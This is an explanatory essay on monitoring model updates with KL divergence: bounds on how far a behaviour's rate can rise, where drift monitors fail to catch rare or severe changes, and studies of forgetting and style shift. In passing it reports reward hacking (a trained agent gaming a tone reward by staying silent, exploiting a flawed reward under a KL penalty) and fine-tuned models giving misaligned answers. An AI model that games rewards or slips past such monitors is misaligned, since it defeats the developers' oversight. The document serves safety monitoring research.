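Take one prompt, one behaviour, and a fixed rule that sorts every possible response into those that show the behaviour and those that don't. Let q be the probability that a response from the vetted checkpoint shows it, and p the same probability for the current checkpoint. If a response y shows the behaviour, its probability under the current checkpoint is p times its probability among all the responses that show it. The vetted checkpoint's probability factors the same way, with q in place of p, so the log ratio of y is

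ln(p/q) + ln[ current(y | shown) / vetted(y | shown) ]

For a response that does not show the behaviour, 1 − p and 1 − q replace p and q, and the second term compares probabilities among the remaining responses. Averaging over the current checkpoint's responses gives

KL(current‖vetted) = kl(p‖q) + p · KL_shown + (1 − p) · KL_absent

where

kl(p‖q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The lower-case kl is the two-outcome divergence, which is the KL between the checkpoints when only the presence or absence of the behaviour in each response is recorded. KL_shown is the KL between the checkpoints' distributions over responses that show the behaviour, and KL_absent is the same for responses that don't.

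In the three-token example, if the behaviour is writing C, its rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the two-outcome divergence is 0.044 nats. KL_shown is zero because C is a single token, and the changed balance between A and B adds the remaining 0.003 of the 0.047 total. If the behaviour is writing B, its rate stays at 0.3, so the two-outcome divergence is zero and all 0.047 nats come from KL_absent.

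KL_shown and KL_absent are themselves KL divergences, so they can't be negative, and the total is always at least kl(p‖q). *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses the same step in a proof, dropping the two conditional terms. The bound is a case of the data-processing inequality, which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) explain in *Fano's inequality for random variables* as the rule that transforming data can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. Here the transformation replaces each response with a yes or a no. Their version also covers average scores between 0 and 1, so the bound applies to a graded toxicity rating as well as a yes-or-no label.

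### How many nats a change of rate takes

If a behaviour's rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the two-outcome divergence is 0.02 · ln 2 + 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.99), or about 0.004 nats. If the share of replies that open with "Certainly" goes from 5% to 95%, the divergence is 2.65 nats, nearly 700 times as much. The smaller divergence would matter more if the behaviour that doubled were dangerous medical advice, since opening with "Certainly" is harmless.

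The formula can also be used in reverse, to bound a behaviour's rate given the total divergence. Suppose the total is 0.05 nats and the vetted checkpoint shows a behaviour in 0.1% of its responses. The current checkpoint's rate can then be at most about 2.3%, because a higher rate would need a two-outcome divergence above 0.05. The rate reaches this limit when KL_shown and KL_absent are zero, meaning that the relative probabilities among responses that show the behaviour, and among those that don't, haven't changed. An update with a KL of only 0.05 nats may therefore have made a behaviour 23 times as common.

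The table gives the highest rate that each total allows.

| Rate under the vetted checkpoint | 0.005 nats | 0.05 nats | 0.5 nats | 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.56% | 2.3% | 13% | 53% |
| 1% | 2.1% | 5.5% | 22% | 77% |
| 10% | 13% | 21% | 50% | 100% |
| Any rate, by Pinsker's inequality | +5 points | +16 points | +50 points | no limit |

Pinsker's inequality sets a simpler limit of √(KL/2) on the change in any rate. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses it to bound the change in how often a model gives harmful responses. The limit is nearly exact for behaviours that occur about half the time, but much too loose for rare ones. At 0.05 nats, it would allow a rate of 0.1% to reach about 16%.

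Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz also prove that the new rate is at most (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q), which can be calculated directly. When q is 0.1%, this bound is 10.8% at 0.05 nats, nearly five times the true limit, and 53.5% at 3 nats, where the true limit is 53.4%. For the small divergences that monitoring usually produces, the exact limit is better, and a short program can find it by trying values of p.

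### What a small divergence guarantees

The limit holds for every behaviour, including those nobody has thought to test for. If sequence-level KL(current‖vetted) on a prompt is 0.05 nats, any kind of response that the vetted checkpoint gave 0.1% of the time can now occur at most 2.3% of the time.

However, putting a number on a particular behaviour requires knowing q, and rare behaviours are hard to measure. If reviewers saw no instance in 300 responses from the vetted checkpoint, the true rate could still be 1%, and 0.05 nats would allow it to reach 5.5%. With no instance in 3,000 responses, the rate could be 0.1%, which gives the 2.3% limit. Reviewing more responses during the safety review therefore allows a stronger guarantee from a later KL reading. The KL is also an estimate, so using its upper confidence limit is sensible. If the estimate is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.005, the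 true value could easily be 0.06, which raises the limit from 2.3% to 2.6%.

The guarantee covers only the prompts that the developer measured, as the models received them. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a training penalty kept the KL small on prompts with added context, but that does not limit the change in unsafe responses in plain chat, where the context is missing. The paper also notes that the weights can move a long way in some directions with almost no increase in KL on the training prompts. Such a movement could matter a good deal on other prompts.

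The rate a given divergence allows also depends on the direction of the KL. Suppose the vetted checkpoint showed a behaviour once in a million responses. A KL(current‖vetted) of 0.05 nats allows that rate to rise to 0.64%, but a KL(vetted‖current) of 0.05 nats allows 4.9%. A trend line based on the vetted checkpoint's stored continuations measures KL(vetted‖current), so it gives the weaker guarantee against new behaviour. KL(current‖vetted) gives the weaker guarantee against lost behaviour. If the vetted checkpoint warned users about a drug interaction in 5% of its responses, the warnings could disappear with a KL(current‖vetted) of 0.051 nats.

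The vetted checkpoint has to be the one whose rates the reviewers know, because KL readings along a chain of checkpoints do not combine into a limit. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a two-outcome example. Suppose the original checkpoint never does something, while a later vetted checkpoint and the current checkpoint both do it 2.5% of the time. Then KL(current‖later) is zero and KL(original‖later) is only 0.025 nats, but KL(current‖original) is infinite.

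Even when the limit holds, the behaviour can get worse without becoming more common. Suppose both checkpoints write insecure code 1% of the time, and KL_shown is 5 nats. The split multiplies KL_shown by 0.01, so it adds only 0.05 nats to the total. Yet 5 nats is enough for a severe kind of flaw to go from one in 148 insecure responses to all of them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in training with a KL penalty, where a model can exploit a flawed reward more severely without raising its KL if it does so less often. A reviewer who cares about severity should define the severe kind as a separate behaviour, with its own, much lower starting rate.

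### What a large divergence leaves open

The total divergence can be large even if a particular behaviour's rate hasn't changed. Kini and colleagues measured 346 nats for DeepScaleR on neutral toxicity prompts, but by the bound for graded scores, the doubling of its toxicity score requires only 0.055 nats. Its refusals of neutral ethics questions rose from none in the audit to 46%, which requires about 2.5 of the 19 nats measured there if the true earlier rate was 0.1%. Longer reasoning, new wording or changes in other behaviours must have produced most of the divergence in both cases.

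A behaviour that explains little of the KL can still be important. If an update has a total KL of 3 nats and dangerous answers have doubled from 1% to 2%, the doubling explains about 0.1% of the total, but it is probably the first thing a reviewer should know.

A large rise in one behaviour does force a large KL, though. *Mining or Synthesis? (2026)* applies the two-outcome bound to models that train on their own best solutions to maths problems. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1% to 95%, the KL on that problem is at least 4.2 nats, however little the style of the answers changes. By the same bound, a harmful response can't go from rare to usual on a reference prompt while the KL on that prompt stays small.

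### Why the bound needs the whole response

Earlier, four conventions gave different figures for one hypothetical 300-token response, including 0.2 nats at the first token, a mean of 0.01 nats per token, and a sum of 3.0 nats. The bound uses only the sum, which allows a behaviour that starts at a rate of 0.1% to reach up to 53%. Using the first-token figure by mistake would give a limit of 6.3%, and using the per-token mean would give 0.8%.

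The first-token KL bounds the change in the rate of any behaviour that the first token settles, such as whether a reply opens with an apology. The sum of the per-token KLs over the first k tokens does the same for any behaviour a reader could recognize from those tokens. Neither bound covers a response that begins with a refusal but gives the requested instructions after the first k tokens.

Cohen and colleagues tested how much a model's behaviour can change under a fixed limit on total KL. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a teacher talking with a student. The base version of Mixtral, an open-weight language model, wrote the student's lines, and the agent earned a reward when those lines had a positive tone. The agent's total KL from the same base model was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because an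 empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL came from the first few replies. Once both sides had gone quiet, the base model also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no KL.

The two-outcome formula explains why such a budget allows so much change. Making a behaviour certain takes at least ln(1/q) nats, where q is the reference model's rate, so 10 nats can be enough for something that the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one in 22,000 real conversations, which suggests that the base model gave silence more probability than the people it learned from would have. A vetted checkpoint may have similar habits that no reviewer has seen, and the bound depends on the checkpoint's real rate.

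They also lengthened the conversation while keeping the total KL the same, which lowered the per-token average. Empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A drift report based on the per-token average would have shown the model moving closer to the reference.

### What an average allows on a single prompt

The bound also holds for averages over a reference set, as Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz show. If the average KL is 0.05 nats and the vetted checkpoint's average rate is 0.1%, the current checkpoint's average rate is at most 2.3%, however the KL is spread across the prompts. The limit for any single prompt is much weaker, because that prompt could account for all of the KL.

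If 100 prompts have an average KL of 0.05 nats, one prompt could have a KL of 5 nats while the rest have none. A behaviour's rate on that prompt could then rise from 0.1% to about 80%. With 3,000 prompts and the same average, the total is 150 nats. Raising a response's probability from 0.1% to 100% takes 6.9 nats, so this could happen on 21 prompts. Those 21 could be the set's only questions about weapons, and the average would still be 0.05 nats. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves a related result for fine-tuning with a limit on average safety loss, where many easy examples can offset severe losses on a few prompts.

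Multiple-choice questions are a useful test because the first token is the whole answer, so token-level KL is enough. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) compared updated models with the versions they replaced, on questions outside the update's intended scope. A model's choice can change only if the KL on that question is at least g²/2, where g appears to be the gap between its two most likely options. This minimum is 0.32 nats for a gap of 0.8 and 0.005 nats for a gap of 0.1. The average KL alone therefore can't show how many answers changed. Variants whose average KL was in the same range, 0.01 to 0.03 nats, changed between 1.4% and 5.2% of their answers.

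At the same average KL, direct preference optimization and plain reinforcement learning changed about 60% as many answers as supervised training. Among variants that changed fewer than 6% of answers, average KL ranked them fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.74. A bound that used the KL on each question reached 0.89.

A limit for a single prompt can be too low if the developer has few responses to it. If a harmful behaviour occurs in 2.3% of responses, a sample of ten has a 79% chance of containing no instance of it, and an estimate from that sample may then leave out most of the KL that the behaviour caused.

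### KL as a guide to rare failures

The bound gives the highest rate possible, but safety decisions often depend on the actual rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use KL to help measure it. In their main example, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters completes a line of code that compares two secret tokens. A plain equality test is a security flaw because its running time can reveal information about the secret. Fine-tuning had made the flaw so rare that 2,000 responses usually contained none, and measuring the rates before and after fine-tuning took a few hundred thousand responses.

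ALE makes the failure common by exaggerating a change in the model's log probabilities. In the three-token example, the update raised C from 10% to 20%. Tripling the change in log probabilities, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, raises C to 55%. Fine-tuning made the coding flaw rarer, so ALE reverses the change and continues past the original model until the flaw is frequent enough to count.

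1. At each of a range of strengths, draw 128 responses and estimate their KL from the original model. Nobody labels these responses.
2. Use the two-outcome formula to turn the KL values into a rough curve of failure rates, and choose a strength on the straight part of the curve, before the rate levels off.
3. Label 1,024 new responses at that strength. In the main example, 124 were failures. Their token probabilities show how fast the rate changes with strength, so the trend can be extended back to the original and fine-tuned models.

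In 37 of 41 measurements, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count, at rates down to a few in 100,000. The largest errors were on complete functions, where one estimate was about an eighth of the direct count and another was five times too high. Direct sampling with the same 1,024 labels found no failures for 30 of 49 short code targets.

The first two steps use KL because of a result from Reichherzer and colleagues, who plotted failure rate against KL for six fine-tuned checkpoints, three that they had trained toward the secure code and three toward the flaw. The curves nearly coincided over a roughly 10,000-fold range of failure rates, although they looked very different when plotted against the strength of the exaggeration.

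The three-part split shows why this could happen. All six started from the same model and answered the same prompt with the same flaw, so they shared one value of q. The responses were a single short expression, so KL_absent could not grow much, and the failures took much the same form each time. The total therefore depends almost entirely on the failure rate. The points on each curve also came from moving along one direction, the change made by its fine-tuning, and all of those changes concerned this flaw.

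An ordinary update meets few of these conditions. The value of q varies between prompts, so 0.5 nats could correspond to a rate of 13% on one prompt and 22% on another, even if nothing else differed (see the table above). A deployed assistant writes hundreds of tokens, and an update that changes its tone or headings adds to KL_absent without producing any failures. Two updates with equal KL could therefore have very different failure rates, and a developer who read a rate off a curve like the one for the coding flaw would usually get it wrong. Reichherzer and colleagues warn that changes within each class can distort their KL estimate for longer outputs. They use KL to choose where to measure and do not guarantee that the extended trend is right.

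Even the original failure rate, q, can't be determined from KL alone. As the exaggerated model approaches a 100% failure rate, its KL levels off at ln(1/q) plus KL_shown. If q is one in 10,000, the first term is 9.2 nats. If a change in the form of the failures adds 2 nats, the KL levels off at 11.2 nats, and estimating q from that value alone gives a rate about seven times too low.

ALE is most useful for monitoring after someone has named a behaviour to worry about. A developer with both checkpoints could exaggerate the difference between them on a high-stakes prompt and find, without labelling anything, the strength at which the behaviour becomes common. A modest number of labels would then be enough to estimate its rate in each checkpoint. Past updates to a real assistant, with labelled failure rates on many kinds of prompt, could provide stronger evidence for reading rates directly from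 KL. If rates plotted against KL fell near one curve across prompts, a threshold in nats would mean much more than it does now, but the split gives little reason to expect that.

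## What experiments show about lost skills, misalignment and style

Experiments are needed to show how far a behaviour's rate usually moves, because a limit shows only how far it can move. Most of these experiments test for lost skills, and there is less evidence on style and dispositions. In the lost-skill experiments, researchers train a model on something new, measure its KL from the original model, and check whether it has become worse at other things. The original model stands in for the vetted checkpoint and the trained model for the current one.

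### Three small models, three tasks

Paula and colleagues used LoRA to train three chat models of up to a billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, on three tasks in turn. In the first, FOMC, the model decides whether a central bank's statement favours higher interest rates, lower rates or neither. ScienceQA consists of school science questions, and NumGLUE-CM of arithmetic problems. Each task had 500 training examples. After training on each task, the researchers computed KL(current‖vetted) at the first token after every prompt in a fixed reference set, and tested the model on all three tasks.

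| Model | Accuracy before training | After FOMC | After ScienceQA | After NumGLUE-CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 40.4% | 3.0 nats, 52.2% | 3.7 nats, 43.8% | 8.0 nats, 32.0% |
| Qwen | 38.0% | 0.5 nats, 52.4% | 0.4 nats, 61.0% | 3.3 nats, 59.1% |
| Llama | 42.5% | 0.5 nats, 53.7% | 0.7 nats, 57.8% | 3.8 nats, 48.5% |

Accuracy here is the average over the three tasks, and all figures are averages of three runs. The starting values are derived from the gains the paper reports.

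Paula and colleagues then repeated the training in the reverse order. Across all 18 trained checkpoints, KL and average accuracy had a correlation of −0.68, so checkpoints with higher KL tended to score lower. The correlation was −0.85 in the original order but only −0.29 in the reverse order, which is not distinguishable from zero with nine checkpoints.

The −0.85 correlation depends heavily on Gemma's three checkpoints. The other six in that order have a correlation of about −0.35. The checkpoints are also not independent, because each one continues from the one before.

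At eight of the nine checkpoints in the table, the model had drifted but its average accuracy was higher than before any training. Qwen gained 21 points while drifting 3.3 nats. An alarm at 3 nats would have stopped Gemma's first update, which raised its average accuracy by 12 points. In the reverse order, Gemma ended 7.4 nats from the original with an accuracy of 40.7%, almost the same as before training.

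The order of the tasks probably matters because the arithmetic task raised KL most in every model, whether it came first or last. When it came last, KL was highest when accuracy had just dropped, but if it came first, training on the other two tasks could raise average accuracy again while KL stayed high.

Some of the first-token shift may come from a change in answer format. The researchers trained the models to reply with a bare letter or number, whereas chat models usually open with words. A first-token measurement fully captures that change, even if the answer is the same. The study doesn't test this explanation, and the paper doesn't describe the reference prompts, so readers can't tell how many call for a short answer.

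The change of format may itself have reduced accuracy. Arithmetic accuracy fell immediately after training on arithmetic, by 21 points for Gemma, 11 for Qwen and 20 for Llama. A small model that used to write out its working and now gives the number at once would probably make more mistakes.

Gemma's larger KL may also reflect the original model's certainty more than the size of the change in its behaviour. The gap between Gemma's two most likely first tokens shrank by 7.8 nats on average, so the original model's top token must typically have been at least 2,400 times as likely as its second. The original Llama was less certain, with an average entropy of at least 0.9 nats. If both models learned to open every reply with a digit, and the original Gemma had given digits a probability of one in 3,000 and the original Llama one in 45, the KL would be 8.0 nats for Gemma and 3.8 for Llama.

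A developer can check whether the KL reflects a change in format by adding an instruction such as "reply with the answer only" to every reference prompt for both checkpoints. If the KL falls sharply, the update mostly taught a format that the vetted checkpoint could already produce on request.

### KL on the task being learned

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found a much tighter link between KL and lost skills in *RL's Razor*, but they measured KL on prompts from the new task instead of a separate reference set. Their best-known result comes from a small image-classification network, where a curve fitted to KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96).

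Researchers first trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. They then trained it on the digits alone, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. They measured forgetting as the accuracy lost on clothing. Across about 500 runs of each of five training methods, KL(vetted‖current) on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² of 0.96), and KL(current‖vetted) explained 93%. Distances between the old and new weights explained only 34% to 58%, and changes in the network's internal activations explained 52% to 55%.

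In their language-model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on maths, science questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. The R² was 0.71, and they attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

Two further tests on the image network suggest that KL from the original network affects forgetting and doesn't merely correlate with it. An even digit can be labeled correctly in many ways, so the researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised training (training on fixed example answers) with those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the second test, supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as the reinforcement learning had.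 In both tests, the network's final output distribution mattered more than the algorithm that produced it.

Reinforcement learning normally causes less forgetting than supervised training, and Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation fits the three-part split of KL. Suppose the original model solves a problem 10% of the time. Among models that always solve it, the one with the lowest KL(current‖vetted) gives the original's correct answers in their original proportions and drops the wrong ones. Its KL is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, all from the change in the rate of correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to this solution. Supervised training on another model's answers also teaches that model's wording, which adds KL without making the answers more correct.

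If forgetting increases with KL, this extra wording can do harm, because a model that learns to write like another model may lose skills unrelated to the task. A large divergence can therefore matter even when most of it looks like style.

### Exceptions in a second study

Chen and colleagues compared similar training methods and reached the same broad conclusion about reinforcement learning, but found a weaker link with KL. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They trained each model on each task in three ways: supervised training on the model's own earlier correct answers, supervised training on correct answers from a much larger Llama model, and reinforcement learning.

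They estimated KL(vetted‖current) and the average accuracy lost on tasks outside the training. For the Qwen model the results were:

| New task | Own earlier answers | Larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.0 nats, 3.0 points lost | 47.8 nats, 6.2 points | 1.5 nats, 0.6 points |
| MMLU | 3.0 nats, 14.0 points | 9.2 nats, 11.9 points | 0.4 nats, 0.5 points |
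| Countdown | 896.1 nats, 19.5 points | 846.6 nats, 29.5 points | 34.9 nats, 0.9 points |

KL values in the hundreds must be sums over whole responses. Training on MMLU produced a KL of 3 nats and a loss of 14 points, while training on Countdown produced 35 nats and a loss of less than one point, so no single threshold in nats would sort these updates correctly.

For both models and all three tasks, reinforcement learning had the lowest KL and lost the least accuracy. KL was much less useful for choosing between the two supervised methods. The run with the higher KL lost more accuracy in only two of the six comparisons. The correlation between KL and accuracy lost was 0.52 across all 18 runs and about 0.37 across the 12 supervised runs.

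The losses can be severe even when the training succeeds. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons against GPT-4 on a test of general conversation. After supervised training on Countdown it won none, and after reinforcement learning it won 42.0%.

Chen and colleagues' results also qualify the theory in *RL's Razor*, which holds that a model's own correct answers are the closest possible target, so supervised training on them should move the model very little. Yet the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points after training on its own MMLU answers, the largest loss among the 18 runs for which they reported KL. This is likely because the model saw at most five stored answers per question and fitted those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. Generating fresh answers before each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting in the Qwen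 models, which supports this explanation.

The form of the training data also affects which skills a model loses. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on programming-contest problems. Its average score on general reasoning tests fell from 58.9 to 45.1 after supervised training on the original problems, and to 56.5 after reinforcement learning on the same problems. Supervised training on versions rewritten as everyday stories with worked reasoning raised the score to 61.6. Developers therefore need to test for lost skills, because they cannot predict them from the training method alone.

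### Why the links differ

The table squares the correlations to put the results on one scale. The two figures for *RL's Razor* come from fitted quadratic curves, which can follow the data more closely than straight lines.

| Study | Where KL was measured | What KL was compared with | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, image network | The new task | Loss on one older task | 96% |
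| Shenfeld and colleagues, language model | The new task | Loss on six unrelated benchmarks | 71% |
| Paula and colleagues, original order | A fixed reference set, first token | Accuracy on the three trained tasks | 72% |
| Paula and colleagues, both orders | The same | The same | 47% |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 evaluation examples | Average loss on other tasks | 27% |
| Paula and colleagues, reverse order | A fixed reference set, first token | Accuracy on the three trained tasks | 8% |

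Much of the difference comes from which runs each study pools. In the image experiment, every run started from the same kind of network and learned the same task. The runs differed mainly in method, learning rate and length of training, so a run that moved further had usually also forgotten more. Chen and colleagues pooled two models and three tasks. For the same model and method, KL on Countdown was between 17 and 300 times as high as on MMLU, probably because the tasks differed in response length and in how much the training answers differed from the original model's. Taking the logarithm of KL raises their correlation only from 0.52 to about 0.62.

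The studies also measure lost skills differently. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested skills outside the new task, where training could do little except lower performance. Paula and colleagues averaged accuracy over the tasks they were teaching, so their figure reflects both learning and forgetting. Learning raises both KL and accuracy, which weakens a negative correlation between the two.

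The direction of the KL divergence and the token positions measured also affect which changes it detects. KL(vetted‖current) is better at detecting behaviour the model has lost, and both studies that used it were looking for lost skills. Paula and colleagues measured KL(current‖vetted) on only the first token, so their measure would show no drift in a model that starts its answer as before but then makes mistakes in its working.

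Sampling noise probably explains part of the weaker result in Chen and colleagues' data, since 100 examples give only a rough average when prompts differ widely. But noise cannot easily explain a loss of 14 points at a divergence of 3 nats when the loss at 35 nats was only 0.9 points.

KL readings are best compared between similar updates. KL may rank successive maths updates to one model quite well, and a developer can learn from past updates how much forgetting usually goes with a given reading. Those past updates are a poor guide to forgetting after an update on a different task. It also helps to measure KL on a separate group of prompts sampled from each update's own task, because *RL's Razor* found the link with forgetting on such prompts. The rest of the reference set is still needed to show side effects.

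### What changes when a model learns to be an assistant

The idea that further training mostly changes style goes back to a comparison of models before and after they were trained as assistants. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-chat answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

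The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly openings, connecting words and parts of lists, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here". Facts that answered the question usually came at positions where both models agreed. KL between the two models was highest at the start of the response and fell from there. Other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

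Lin and colleagues took this as evidence that fine-tuning teaches a model a style and adds little knowledge. To test this idea, they gave base models a system prompt and three example answers in an assistant's style, with no further training. On their own evaluation, a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model matched or surpassed the fine-tuned version.

The finding is weaker evidence about dispositions than it seems, because Lin and colleagues grouped "cannot", "sorry" and the beginnings of apologies with style, and these were among the tokens that shifted. The token at which a response declines a request matters most to a safety reviewer, and a change at 1% of positions could turn every refusal into compliance.

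Like a benchmark that looks only at the most likely token, the method also misses any shift that leaves the top token in place. And because the base model always continues text that the chat model wrote, the comparison measures agreement between the two models only once the answer is under way. On its own, the base model might never have begun that answer.

The 2026 studies described earlier found that reasoning models' divergence on safety prompts can stay high, or peak, long after the opening tokens.

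Researchers also disagree about where the style of AI text comes from. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared how often 24 stylistic features, such as headers, bullet points and the phrase "delve into", appear in the output of 13 models and in human-written text. The models included four pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The difference within each pair was not statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that instruction tuning is not the source of the style.

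That conclusion is too strong for the data. In three of the four pairs, the instruction-tuned model exaggerated the features more than twice as much as its base model, and a test with only 24 features per model has little chance of confirming such a difference. A single feature can also dominate the averages. For one OLMo model, the features appeared on average 105 times as often as in human text, and headers alone account for 87 of that 105.

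These studies all compare a base model with an assistant, while a drift monitor compares an assistant with a later version of itself. The vetted checkpoint already has the assistant's style, so less of the divergence after an ordinary update may come from openings and disclaimers. But the two Gemini versions that Kempf and colleagues compared still differed mainly in formatting, so style can dominate the changes in later updates too.

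### Refusals that stayed put

A model's output distribution can change while the behaviour a reviewer is monitoring stays the same. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on examples of helpful conversation, harmless conversation or both. At regular intervals they ran each model on 750 fixed prompts and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its next-token distributions at successive checkpoints.

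The models' next-token distributions changed during training, but the three that started as base models still refused about 2% to 3% of harmful requests, which the researchers treat as the noise floor of their measurement. The fourth model, Phi-3, had already been instruction-tuned. Its refusal rate rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the kind of conversation in its training data.

A drift monitor would have detected changes in all four models, but a reviewer studying refusals would have found relevant outputs only in the instruction-tuned one. This difference seems to come from the starting model. Base models do not habitually refuse, and a small amount of LoRA training apparently did not teach them to, even on data meant to teach harmlessness. This explanation is tentative because the study included only one instruction-tuned model.

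The refusal rate is also a coarse measure, because a model can become more willing to give partial instructions, or less careful about warnings, while refusing outright just as often. Malhotra and colleagues found that the geometry of the models' internal activations reorganized early in training, and that this reorganization peaked no later than the change in outputs. This supports looking beyond refusals, but it doesn't show that the internal change affected anything a user would notice.

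### How much of a divergence belongs to a named trait

If a reviewer can label responses for a trait, the three-part split can be used to calculate how much of the total change comes from a change in the trait's rate. This share is the two-outcome divergence for the trait divided by the total KL. For DeepScaleR, based on the figures given earlier, the share is about 13% for refusals of neutral ethics questions and 0.02% for toxicity.

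Misalignment can account for a small share of the KL divergence. The rise to about 20% misaligned answers in Betley and colleagues' GPT-4o model requires only about 0.9 nats, if the true starting rate was 0.1%. Gemma's switch to bare letters and numbers, if that is what happened, produced up to 8 nats at one token. Ranking changes by nats would therefore put a new answer format far above misaligned answers such as recommending that humanity be enslaved.

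The shares of the KL that different traits explain can overlap, so they do not simply add up. For example, if the current checkpoint refuses more often and its refusals are all short, counting the rise in refusals and the rise in short answers separately counts part of the same change twice. A reviewer can avoid this by labelling each response for both traits and computing the KL over the four combinations. This gives the share that the two traits explain together, but how to divide it between them remains a matter of choice.

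An overall rate can hide differences between strata, just as an overall KL can. Suppose a reference set has five equal strata, and the vetted checkpoint showed a harmful behaviour 0.1% of the time. One update raises the rate to 10% in every stratum. Another raises it to 50% on medical questions and changes nothing else. Both have an average rate of about 10%, and the minimum overall KL needed for each change is similar, at 0.37 and 0.55 nats. Neither average clearly distinguishes a model that is slightly unreliable everywhere from one that should not be answering medical questions at all.

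One model that Kaczér and colleagues trained with a KL penalty looked nearly safe on general questions, but more than a third of its answers to medical questions were still misaligned.

### Judged behaviour rates

KL needs to be paired with a direct count of behaviour. The developer samples both checkpoints' responses to the same high-stakes prompts, and a judge (a person or another language model) marks which responses show each behaviour of concern. The vetted checkpoint's responses need judging only once, unless the judge changes.

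Detecting a rise in a rare behaviour takes many responses. The table gives the number needed from each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting a rise at the 5% significance level, first with a perfect judge and then with one that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses.

| Rise in the true rate | Perfect judge | Judge with 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 1,100 | 5,000 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 5,500 |
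| 1% to 5% | 280 | 480 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 220 |

False positives matter most when the behaviour is rare, because they outnumber the real cases. If the judge makes the same mistakes on both checkpoints, the comparison is still fair, only noisier. But a change in the model's style can change the judge's mistakes. If an update adds cautious phrases to ordinary answers, the judge might count more of them as refusals, and the refusal rate would appear to rise even though the model helps as often as before. Someone should read a sample of the flagged responses from each checkpoint before treating a difference as real.

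The strata with the highest stakes need judged rates after every major update, whatever their KL, because KL can miss small changes in serious behaviour. A rise from 1% to 2% in the rate of a behaviour can take as little as 0.004 nats, while serving noise alone may add 0.3 nats over a 300-token response. Large changes cannot happen without a substantial KL on the prompts concerned, so in the other strata it is reasonable to save money by judging only where KL has risen.

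Skills need their own tests, with a grader that accepts any reasonable answer format. Shenfeld and colleagues note that a drop in benchmark accuracy can reflect a formatting mismatch instead of a lost ability. Safety scores should be kept separate from other scores. Chen and colleagues average losses across knowledge, arithmetic and two safety tests, so a ten-point loss could mean that a model is worse at maths or that it is easier to get harmful answers from.

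Simple style counts, such as response length, the share of responses with headers or tables, and the most common opening words, help explain a rise in KL and take almost no compute. If KL and the number of headers rise together on a stratum while judged behaviour and accuracy stay level, formatting is the most likely cause. The developer can check by adding a request for headers to the vetted checkpoint's prompt and measuring the KL again. Lin and colleagues' success with three example answers suggests that a prompt can reproduce a good deal of style, although nobody seems to have used such a prompt as a control in drift monitoring. The added instruction has to cover only layout, because examples that include warnings or refusals would also change which requests the vetted checkpoint complies with.
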